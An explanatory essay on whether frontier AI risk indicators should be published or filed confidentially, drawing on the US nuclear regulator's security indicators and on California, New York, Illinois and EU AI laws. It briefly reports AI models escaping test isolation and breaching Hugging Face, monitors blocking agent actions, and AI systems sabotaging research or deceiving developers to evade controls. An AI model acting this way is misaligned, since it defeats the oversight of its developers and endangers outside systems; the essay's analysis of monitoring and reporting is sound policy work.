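# Publishing frontier AI risk indicators or filing them confidentially with a regulator

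## What a risk indicator is and who can be told it

Frontier AI developers are the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's rules for the largest of them cover about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

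Frontier AI companies collect figures on how risky their own systems and practices are, such as how many times a model broke out of its limits, how often a safeguard fails under test, and how much of the research AI now does. Someone has to decide who sees each figure. Other industries have faced this decision for longer. The US nuclear regulator, for example, publishes performance indicators for power plants every quarter but withholds the ones on security. Legislators have now begun to make the decision for AI.

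### Indicators, incident reports and safety frameworks

A risk indicator is a figure that a developer measures the same way each period and that shows whether its risk is rising or its safeguards are weakening.

Anthropic published a risk indicator in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated its research and development tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Anthropic's model, Claude, "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that it could finish most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Anthropic treats this as a risk because AI that helps build more capable AI could make the results harder for people to understand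 or control.

The same release had a second figure, which shows why "the same way each period" belongs in the definition. An automatic monitor checks every action that Anthropic's internal AI agents are about to take. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 21,000 in total. Nobody can tell from one month whether that rate is good, because a low rate could equally mean well-behaved agents or a lax monitor. A change in the rate next quarter will mean something if the monitor's rules have stayed the same, but very little if Anthropic has rewritten them.

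Writers on risk management often distinguish two kinds of indicator. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "key risk indicator" for a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking task, and "key control indicator" for a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. It proposes pairing them and giving each a threshold, so that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. The thresholds are tied to a risk tolerance, the amount of harm society will accept, for instance "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In principle, any two of these three values (the two thresholds and the tolerance) determine the third. In the broader usage here, "risk indicator" covers both kinds.

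An incident report is a different thing, because it describes one event. OpenAI issued one in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some events of this general sort trigger a legal duty to report. The term in California, New York and Illinois is "critical safety incident", and the definitions differ. California's covers four cases:

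- someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorization, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Plenty of what an indicator would count never gets near that list.

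The July case also shows what a report on one event can leave out. Before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's own technical report. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also wrote a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. A monthly count of escapes from test environments might have helped somebody notice a trend in the earlier signs. Staff would have had to record each escape, and the count would have missed any that nobody detected.

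A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities a developer regards as dangerous and which safeguards it will add when a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are both examples, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists seven names for this kind of document. A framework needs indicators because a promise to act when risk reaches some level can't be carried out unless somebody measures that level. Developers can also publish indicators without saying what level would make them act. Anthropic and OpenAI both report figures on how far AI has taken over their research, yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that neither has proposed a threshold at which those figures would trigger limits. A reader of the 26% figure therefore learns that it rose quickly but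 has to work out alone what figure would be too high.

### Who could act on a figure

Who is told a risk indicator matters because the developer holds the information and other people have decisions that depend on it. Some of the most important figures concern internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, which may begin long before customers see the model and may continue even if they never do. Outsiders can test a released model but cannot watch what an unreleased one does to a company's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks show a lot about what AI systems can do, but that showing how much they speed up AI development takes evidence from inside the companies. Researchers can make a fair guess at a few things from public sources, such as staff numbers or how a company divides its computing power, but they cannot estimate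 in this way how often an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment.

That last figure is one of fourteen that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether human oversight keeps up. The paper calls it "AI subversion incidents", meaning the number and severity of cases in which an AI system tried to undermine real research work, for example by hiding misbehaviour. It is a good test case because almost everyone with a stake in AI safety could use it.

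A regulator, a public body with legal power over the developer, could send inspectors if the count rose for three quarters in a row. Chan and colleagues mention a stronger step, requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Other government agencies have narrower jobs. If a cybersecurity agency learned that one company's models were attacking the company's internal network more and more often, it could warn operators of similar networks to close the same security holes.

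An auditor, an outside firm with access to company records, could check the figure by recounting the incidents from the logs, and could refuse to vouch for the total. Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Independent experts in universities and non-profits may have less access but more freedom. They could judge whether the developer's explanation for a rise in the figure is sound, and tell the government if it is not.

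Rival developers could quickly use the information to test their own models for the same behaviour before the next training run, but the company most wants to keep its methods from them. Investors could decide whether to hold their shares or press the board about spending on safeguards. Among the public, a customer such as a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could pick the one with the better record, and a voter could back a candidate who wants stricter rules.

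These decisions need different amounts of detail. A regulator considering a penalty needs the exact figure, its definition and the underlying records. The hospital needs figures it can compare across companies and has no use for the logs. A rival gains most from an account of how the behaviour came about and little from the total.

### An early proposal to tell different people different things

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases a reporting scheme on that difference, sorting what developers know into three categories. Information on development and deployment (training data, computing resources, how a model is built and where it will be used) would go only to government. Information on risks and harms, including test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses, would go to government, other participating developers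 and independent experts. Information on mitigations, meaning safeguards and internal controls, would go to the same three groups. A report on a hazardous use of a model would therefore describe the use but omit the model's architecture, training methods and data. Competitors would learn what could make their own systems safer, but not how to copy the model.

Under the scheme, only developers that contribute information receive any, which encourages companies to join and prevents free-riding. Government recipients must be able to keep the information secret, understand it, and act on it impartially and with proper legal authority. A developer might share evidence of dangerous capabilities with only some agencies. If a report could damage a company's reputation, rivals and experts would receive it without the company's name, while government would receive the name too. Kolt and colleagues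 acknowledge that removing the name may not hide the developer's identity, since readers can sometimes infer it from the tests the developer ran.

The categories overlap, as the paper also concedes. A technique for making a model follow instructions both improves the product and reduces the risk, so it belongs in two categories with different recipients. The same problem affects indicators. Anthropic put about 6% of its AI research computing into safety work in one sample week of July 2026. That figure could count as information about mitigation, which rivals and experts should see, or about how the company allocates its resources, which only government should see. The paper offers no precise rule, only worked examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity.

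A bigger gap is that the paper does not include the public or investors among the recipients. It is about getting safety information to people who can use it under secure conditions. It also predates the regular figures that companies now publish, and mostly covers documents and test results.

Laws have since adopted parts of the idea, though not necessarily because of the paper. California requires developers to publish some documents and file others confidentially. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the EU's code of practice as voluntary but the default way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under the code, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, while the public gets a summary, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. Rival companies exchange information by private agreement. Six signed one through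 an industry body in March 2025, covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

### The range between publishing and filing in confidence

A developer can disclose a risk indicator to everyone, only to the regulator, or in one of four forms in between. For example, several developers might measure the share of AI agents' actions that their monitors block.

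- Public disclosure: the developer or the regulator releases the figure to anyone, with the developer's name on it.
- Delayed release: the same named figure comes out after a fixed time, say a year.
- Redacted release: the public gets the developer's report on its monitor with some passages removed and, ideally, the reason for each removal stated.
- Aggregated release: the public gets a total or an average over several developers and no individual figures.
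- Status-only release: the public learns which side of a threshold the developer's figure falls on, without the figure.
- Confidential submission: the developer files the figure with a regulator, which may use it but may not publish it.

Publication and confidential filing can be combined. A regulator might publish an indicator's status at once but keep the exact figure confidential for a year, then publish it.

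People who favour publication expect it to work through accountability and the market. A company has a reason to keep a number from worsening if customers, critics and newspapers will see it, and a company with a good record can win business on it. California's legislature made a similar argument in the statute's findings, writing that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Publication also lets outsiders see whether the regulator acted. Some developers accept at least part of this case. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic intends to keep publishing its measurements to narrow the gap between what the laboratories know about their own development and what the public knows.

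People who favour confidentiality argue that publishing a figure may expose a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publication may also create an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. For example, a breakdown of which attacks get past a safeguard is useful to the next attacker. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of subversion incidents as moderate to high because public knowledge of them could reveal specific vulnerabilities and shake confidence in the company's products. They recommend that governments build confidential reporting for this indicator and three others, perhaps with industry-wide totals, but they rate staff surveys on AI use as hardly sensitive at all.

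The other argument for confidentiality is that companies will report more, and more honestly, if their reports cannot become public. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the value of shared information "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It was describing voluntary exchange, and the reasoning fits less well when people extend it to compulsory filing, as they commonly do. Keeping a figure from the public protects a company from competitors and some lawsuits, but not from a penalty, since the regulator who reads the filing is the one who can impose it. Kolt and colleagues raise a related worry, that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously. A duty to disclose to a regulator could have that effect too, and the remedy they propose is legal protection for companies that report.

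## How the US nuclear regulator publishes some indicators and withholds others

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States. Since 2000 it has published risk indicators for each plant by name, and until 2004 these included security indicators. The NRC spent the next eight years deciding how much security information to make public again, and since 2012 it has published only whether each plant's security result is good or worse than good. It has therefore tried most of the forms of release on the same set of plants, and its staff recorded their reasons at the time.

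### From a plant's report to a colour

The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) covers reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards against theft and attack. It divides these areas into seven "cornerstones", including security.

Every quarter, the plant's operator counts certain events, calculates the indicators and sends them to the NRC. The NRC describes this reporting on its website as voluntary, but the inspections that run alongside it are mandatory. The NRC compares each figure with already published thresholds and gives it a colour. Green means the plant met the objective, white means it fell outside the range the NRC expects of utilities, and yellow and red mark larger departures. The NRC posts the results for each plant, normally in January, April, August and November, according to its *ROP Update Schedule*.

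The easiest indicator to follow counts unplanned scrams, which are sudden reactor shutdowns that nobody scheduled. A reactor that runs all year has more chances to scram than one that spends months under repair, so the NRC uses a rate. It takes the number of unplanned scrams over the last four quarters, divides by the hours for which the reactor was running, and multiplies by 7,000 (about 80% of the hours in a year). NRC's *Quarterly Performance Indicators* gives the thresholds: above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. For a reactor that ran for 7,800 hours, the results come out like this:

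| Unplanned scrams in a year | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | Green |
| 4 | 3.6 | White |
| 7 | 6.3 | Yellow |
| 28 | 25.1 | Red |

With three scrams, this reactor would stay green at 2.7. If it had run for only 6,500 hours, three scrams would put it at 3.2, which is white.

Some indicators are percentages that should stay high, such as the share of correct decisions in emergency drills, which turns white below 90% and yellow below 70% and has no red level. Five others estimate how much faults in back-up safety systems add to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. They turn white above one in a million, yellow above one in a hundred thousand and red above one in ten thousand. The NRC can set these risk thresholds because engineers have spent decades building models of how reactors fail.

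The NRC decides in advance how it will respond to an indicator's colour. Its inspectors also grade their findings green, white, yellow or red, and the indicators and findings together place each plant in a column of a table called the Action Matrix. Plants in worse columns get more inspection. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research led by Claude has no predetermined response attached.

Replacing an indicator can change reactors' colour ratings even when their performance has not changed. In 2006 the NRC replaced the indicators for back-up safety systems. Operators had reported three white results in the first quarter under the old set. Under the new set the number rose sharply, much as a trial run had predicted, and eight reactors moved into a column with closer oversight. Someone who saw only the colours might have thought that American reactors had become less reliable.

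### The withdrawal of the security figures in 2004

Until September 11, 2001, almost everything about security inspections was public except specifics such as guard plans and alarm layouts. According to the NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008), the public could then look up a plant's security performance and compare it with that of similar plants.

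Some of what the public could see in 2002 survives in tables that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had helped develop the oversight process, later attached to comments to the NRC. The group noted in UCS (2008) that each reactor then had 15 safety indicators and three security indicators. In the second quarter of 2002 most reactors were green, Kewaunee and Quad Cities 1 each had a yellow safety indicator, and the two LaSalle reactors each had a white security indicator. The next quarter's inspection findings included a yellow for security at the Vermont Yankee plant. The online entry referred to "response strategy weaknesses" but did not describe them, and it recorded that an NRC specialist had confirmed the measures taken to compensate.

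After the September 11 attacks, the NRC changed its test for what to withhold twice. The 2002 test covered information that would give "a clear and significant benefit" to a terrorist. In May 2004 the commissioners, the presidential appointees who run the agency, widened it to anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" in planning or carrying out an attack. The second test covers far more information. For example, the location of a plant's main gate is useful to an attacker but not much of a benefit, since anyone can drive past and see it.

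The NRC stopped publishing the security indicators at about the same time, in a separate decision. On February 5, 2004, the staff gave the commissioners six options, ranging from restoring the pre-September 2001 arrangements to taking security out of the oversight process. On March 29, the commissioners told the staff to keep security in the process but publish none of it. The NRC announced this on August 4.

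Tracy (2004), who directed the NRC's nuclear security division, told the consumer group Public Citizen that the NRC would keep figures up to the first quarter of 2004 online but would not publish later ones. He explained that the older figures were already public, and that their age and the repairs made since then should make them less useful to an adversary. That reasoning supports delayed release rather than permanent secrecy, but the NRC did not draw that conclusion. Tracy also confirmed that the withheld figures were "sensitive" but unclassified. To withhold them, the NRC relied on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records.

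The NRC's website gives a later origin for the policy. NRC's *Inspection Findings* credits the commissioners' decision of November 9, 2004 on a staff paper numbered SECY-04-0191. That can't be when the withholding started, because the figures had already disappeared in August. The November decision approved a general framework for deciding which unclassified information about power reactors to hold back, and so gave the policy a broader footing. (The NRC's 2008 chronology dates it November 8.)

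All three commissioners then in office voted for it, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2004). Edward McGaffigan wrote that no law required the NRC to volunteer sensitive information that could help an adversary, and that it should not do so. Jeffrey Merrifield asked the staff to write documents in a way that let the NRC disclose as much as possible. Two weeks earlier, the NRC had closed its entire online document library to the public so that staff could search it for sensitive material.

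### Partial reopening, 2006 to 2012

After the public lost access to the figures, the NRC kept sending security inspection reports to states with plants, to neighbouring states within ten miles of a plant, and to states that had promised to help in an emergency. Congress received a classified report on mock attacks, in which a team posing as intruders tries to reach vital equipment, and the public got an unclassified version with totals and no plant names. For 2008, the NRC reported 182 security inspections and 133 findings, 125 of very low significance and eight of low to moderate significance.

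In August 2005 the commissioners asked for ways to be more open. Reyes (2006), in *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process*, replied as the agency's executive director. He admitted that withholding made the NRC's own goal of openness hard to meet and that the staff had received numerous complaints. He offered three options:

- keep publishing nothing about individual plants;
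- publish the cover letter of each security inspection report, either with a sentence refusing to confirm or deny any problems or with a statement of whether inspectors had found any and in which area;
- publish the reports themselves with passages removed, after the operator had made permanent repairs.

Reyes recommended the more informative cover letter. He thought redacted reports would be "of marginal value" once staff had removed everything sensitive, and he estimated that they would take six extra full-time staff a year, compared with one for the letters. He also thought publishing more would give operators another reason to improve. The letter would stay confidential if a weakness had only a temporary fix that an attacker might get around. The commissioners agreed in April 2006. Smith (2006), in *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*, reported that the letters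 would indicate whether inspectors had found problems and that the operator had corrected or compensated for them, but not what the problems were.

In October 2007 the staff told the commissioners that it was considering publishing the security indicator results again. It held four public meetings and invited comments in the summer of 2008. In *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, Reyes's successor, Borchardt (2008), then recommended putting each plant's security trend back on the website, alongside the colour of any security finding. By then the NRC had dropped two of the three security indicators.

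Borchardt would release information only if it did not reveal a weakness or help anyone plan an attack, and if the operator had already corrected or compensated for the problem. He thought the security indicator met these conditions because its formula was public, its results described the past, and operators had to act promptly if they crossed a threshold. He did not recommend fully restoring the pre-2001 system, because redacting reports and procedures would take a lot of work for a marginal gain in openness.

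The commissioners rejected the plan on January 21, 2009, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2008*. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had supported the proposal, reported that the vote was two to two, with the fifth seat vacant. A tie counts as a rejection under the NRC's rules, according to POGO's *NRC Stalemates on Security Improvements*. The indicator therefore stayed secret under the existing rules, although no majority had voted to keep it secret.

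In 2011 the commissioners approved a smaller change, mainly for the NRC's own convenience. The agency had been running a separate action matrix for security, and staff found that this could constrain its response to a plant with problems in both security and safety, as NRC's *Operating Reactor Security Assessment Program* (2012) explains. A single matrix took effect on July 1, 2012, and security results returned to the website with the quarterly update that August. NRC (2012) announced that results of very low significance would appear as green and anything worse as blue, whatever its real colour. The current wording is "Green or Greater-Than-Green".

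This release gives only a status, and an incomplete one. The public can see the security indicator's threshold for white, 0.08, but not where any plant stands against it. The status may also reveal more than the NRC intends. A single white result puts a plant in a different column of the Action Matrix, which the NRC publishes, than a single red one does. Anyone who knows that a plant's only problem is in security might therefore be able to tell from its column roughly how serious the problem is.

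### Were the reasons good enough?

The Commission gave its reason publicly. NRC (2004) quoted the chairman, Nils Diaz, as saying that the commissioners had weighed openness against "the concern that sensitive information might be misused by those who wish us harm". Tracy added that, in hindsight, much of what the NRC used to publish could help such people.

UCS objected that the NRC's staff had already reviewed this question twice and found no undue risk. The first review was around 1999, when the NRC was designing the process, and the second came after the attacks, when the NRC took its website down, rechecked the security indicators and findings, and put them back. UCS complained that nobody had explained what changed in 2004. Diaz and Tracy had both given reasons, but neither explained how an attacker could use a quarterly indicator or why the earlier reviews had been mistaken. The account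 of those two reviews is UCS's own, but Borchardt's paper lends it support, because in 2008 the NRC's staff came to much the same conclusion about the remaining indicator.

UCS suggested that the commissioners wanted to avoid bad headlines, since plants had often failed mock attacks before 2001 and full-scale tests were due to resume in November 2004. The timing fits, but UCS offered no document or witness to support the theory, and the NRC later published totals from the tests.

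Two better arguments support the NRC's position. The first is that a weakness repaired at one plant may still exist, undiscovered, at another. NRC guidance from 2005, which Reyes cited, gave this as the reason for usually withholding details even after a repair. This is a strong reason to hide the details of a finding, but it applies only weakly to indicators, since an index of how often security equipment was out of service doesn't show how to get into a plant. The second argument is that named results might let an attacker pick the weakest plant. Reyes accepted that people could build rough trends for individual sites from the cover letters, but he thought this shouldn't help anyone exploit a weakness.

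UCS answered the worry about picking out weak plants by pointing out that operators must fix or compensate for a security problem as soon as inspectors find it. If publishing a past problem is still dangerous, the group argued, then the compensating measures can't be very effective and the plant's real protection is that attackers don't know about the problem. This is a good challenge to the NRC's confidence in its own rules, but it goes a little too far, because a temporary measure might protect a plant well enough against an attacker who doesn't know about it and less well against one who does.

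POGO (2008) pointed out that someone in Westchester County, New York, who worried about the Indian Point plant would find no mention of it in the NRC's annual security report, because the report named no plants. POGO also argued that publicity makes other operators behave better. After film emerged of guards asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, one operator told his staff to watch for inattention and long overtime "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here".

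The Peach Bottom case suggests that embarrassment at one plant can be felt at others, but the evidence is one remark, reported by a group that wanted more disclosure. A video caused the embarrassment, and no indicator was involved. POGO (2009) recounted that an NRC regional office had found no safety problems at the plant in March 2007 and changed its view in September, after it learned of the video. A published security colour would probably not have revealed the sleeping guards, since it could only reflect what the operator and the inspectors already knew.

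The nuclear industry thought the NRC had the balance about right. Its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, pointed to the public meetings, the cover letters and the safety results already online.

### The industry's confidential ratings

American nuclear operators also grade one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body the utilities set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect every plant, and rates each one from 1 (best) to 5. It gives the rating to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive but does not publish it. Chief executives also learn how their plants compare with their peers', and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

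The NRC's colours show outsiders whether a plant is meeting the regulator's objectives and, if it isn't, whether the regulator is responding. INPO tries to push plants well above the legal minimum, which requires staff to talk frankly to its visitors about their own mistakes. Staff have less reason to hold back if the visitors won't publish what they hear.

INPO has resisted attempts to end that secrecy. After it shared some of its reports with the NRC, a project linked to Public Citizen sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports because INPO had shared them voluntarily and did not normally release such material.

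INPO's history doesn't show that confidential ratings work better than public ones. Every plant has been under both INPO's confidential ratings and the NRC's current public ones since 2000, and the NRC rated plants publicly in other ways before that, so any improvement could have come from either system or from something else. INPO's nearest equivalent in AI is the private information exchange that six companies run through the Frontier Model Forum, but INPO also judges its members, and an insurer charges them more for a bad result. INPO has never replaced the NRC as regulator.

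### Investors and state regulators

Public ratings are supposed to work partly by putting financial pressure on utilities. A utility with a plant rated white or yellow may face extra inspection, repairs and a long shutdown, all of which matter to shareholders. State utility regulators, who decide which costs customers pay, might also consider a poor rating when judging whether an operator let a plant run down.

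The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) called the oversight process "a publicly available report card" and claimed that Wall Street has been known to lower its projections for companies when their ratings worsen. It argued from this that hiding security results protects the operators who most deserve scrutiny. The mechanism is plausible, but UCS named no company or date and gave no figures, so its claim about Wall Street is weak evidence.

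Researchers could check whether NRC ratings affect investors and state regulators. The colour ratings go back to 2000, and before that the NRC gave plants numerical scores in several areas and kept a "watch list" of those that worried it most. A study could look at a utility's share price or borrowing costs when one of its plants joined the list or changed colour. But a bad rating often comes with an equipment failure or a shutdown, which investors would react to anyway, so the study would have to find cases where the rating itself was new information. For state regulators, the equivalent evidence would be a decision on customers' bills that depended on an NRC score and not just on the cost of the shutdown.

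### Fewer inspections and the same indicators

The NRC staff has also recommended revising routine security inspections, in addition to the changes to the wider oversight process that it had already outlined in SECY-25-0045. A cut in inspection hours would first affect the findings, which inspectors produce. The indicators come from the operators' own counts, so their formulas and thresholds could stay the same. Inspectors who spend less time at a plant will probably find less, so the NRC's website might make plants look safer. The public would also be relying more on figures that operators supply, with fewer people on site who might notice an error in them.

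### Where the comparison with AI holds

Some of the NRC's practice would carry over to AI quite easily. The operator holds the data and reports it on a fixed schedule. The regulator publishes the formula and thresholds before anyone knows the results, and sets a response for each colour. An indicator for AI agents' attempts to get past their controls could closely follow the scram indicator, dividing by the number of agent actions instead of running hours. Anthropic's figure of one blocked decision in 47,000 is already a rate of this kind.

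The NRC's approach is harder to apply to frontier AI when the regulator has to choose the thresholds. A white indicator means that a plant is outside the normal range, and the NRC can define that range because it oversees about a hundred similar reactors. Frontier AI has perhaps five to eight large developers, which have different models, use them differently, and decide for themselves what their monitors should block. If one developer's rate is three times another's, the cause could again be the agents or the monitor, and there are too few companies to tell which rate is unusual. The NRC can also estimate the probability of disaster from a faulty cooling pump, but there is no accepted model for doing this with an AI safeguard's failure rate.

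Having only a few companies also makes secrecy harder. The NRC can publish the total number of security findings without identifying any one plant, because there are so many plants. If a regulator published a total for five AI companies, each company could subtract its own figure and make a decent guess at the others'. This is a more serious problem for rival AI companies than for most utilities, which have little to gain from knowing how often a competitor's pumps fail.

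The security exception would also cover a far larger share of the indicators for AI. Only one of the NRC's seven cornerstones is about deliberate attack, and the indicators for the other six stay public. For AI, misuse by hostile people is one of the main risks the indicators are meant to measure. The failure rate of a safeguard against weapons questions, for example, is a safety result that an attacker would also like to know. A regulator that copied the NRC's 2004 test and withheld whatever might be useful to an adversary could end up withholding most of its figures on misuse.

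## What AI laws now make public and what they keep confidential

The NRC decides figure by figure what to publish, while AI lawmakers have mostly decided document by document. Developers usually publish their safety plans on their websites and usually send their incident reports to a government office that does not have to release them. Few of these documents have to contain a risk indicator.

The California and European Union rules are in force. New York's take effect on January 1, 2027, and the US federal government is still designing a reporting process.

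### California's two public documents

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) on September 29, 2025. The law requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, protects the weights of unreleased models, responds to incidents, and manages risks from using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

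The second public document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need to include only seven basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, and none of the seven is about risk.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most developers already publish a "system card" with each major model, and the Act lets them put the required information there. Developers may redact both public documents on certain grounds.

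### California's confidential filings

A company must publish a transparency report only for models it releases to outsiders. A large developer also sends the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does this every three months unless it tells the office in writing that it has chosen "another reasonable schedule."

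OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Act lets OES and the Attorney General forward incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but it doesn't include the summaries in what they may forward. OES's yearly report on incidents doesn't have to cover them either. The public can read how a company plans to assess its internal use but has no right to learn what it found.

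Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer would still have to file with OES within the 15 days, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that legislators received shortly before the final votes.

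An incident report needs four things:

- the date;
- the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether the company was using the model internally.

Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a single confidential portal for their reports, developers' incident reports and the internal-use summaries. OES must review developers' submissions but does not have to review those from the public.

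All of these filings are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's version of the Freedom of Information Act. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such a limit, and they did so in one sentence, finding that the filings may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". They did not mention trade secrets there, although the Act protects them elsewhere.

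This is a good reason to withhold an incident report while the incident is still going on. It is a weaker reason to withhold a routine quarterly summary, because there may be no incident to respond to. Lawmakers would then have to rely on the public-safety half, which applies if the summary describes a weakness that somebody could exploit. The exemption covers all summaries, including those that describe no such weakness.

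From January 1, 2027, OES will summarise the critical safety incident reports it has received in an annual report, and the Attorney General will do the same for warnings from employees who work on these risks. Both reports must be anonymised and aggregated, and will go to the Legislature and the governor.

The public may not see the yearly reports. According to the committee's analysis for legislators, OES would "publish" a summary of both kinds of report, but the Act splits that job between the two offices and doesn't explicitly require either to publish. The exemption from public records requests doesn't cover the yearly reports, so a journalist who asked for one would probably get it.

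### How internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. The committee's analysis lists the removal of this requirement among a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some types of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

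The analysis does not link the changes to particular objections, so it does not show who wanted the assessments kept private or why. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it.

The committee's analysis gives a political reason, and the Act gives a safety reason. Both may be sincere. But the committee also thought information about internal use was especially important, because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". That is a good argument for telling a regulator, which the final Act requires. It is also an argument for telling the public only if the public could do something useful with the information, which the analysis doesn't discuss.

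Lawmakers could also have made redacted versions of the internal-use summaries public. SB 53 already allows redaction in frameworks and transparency reports. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the public redacted copies of developers' records and let the Attorney General request the full ones. Neither of the recorded reasons explains why the drafters of SB 53 withheld the summaries completely.

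### New York and Illinois

After Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, legislators amended it to follow California's law more closely. Large developers must publish a safety framework, as in California. The main difference for the regulator is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and that office must report on its own work every year.

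The choice of department could matter for risk indicators. New York's financial regulator collects regular reports from banks and insurers in standard formats, so its staff know how to ask every company for the same number each quarter, while California's OES mostly handles fires, earthquakes and other emergencies.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Because the states define the term differently, a developer operating in all three states may have to decide separately under each law whether an event counts. If the states later publish yearly totals, the sum of those totals would be unreliable, because one incident could appear in several totals and a borderline one in only some.

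The state laws apply to frontier developers, and some researchers think this leaves out a growing share of the risk. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, responded to New York's new regulation by calling for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents. They cited a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. An attack like that could happen without a frontier developer's involvement, and then none would have to report it. This gap in incident reporting matters less for risk indicators, which depend on a company keeping records of its own systems.

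### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks and to report serious incidents. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the details. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and a company that hasn't signed has to show compliance another way.

Signatories give the EU's AI Office much more than California's OES receives. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company must send the office its full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also send a report on each of its riskiest models by the time it puts the model on the European market. It can get up to 15 extra business days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless,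 for example, the model hasn't changed.

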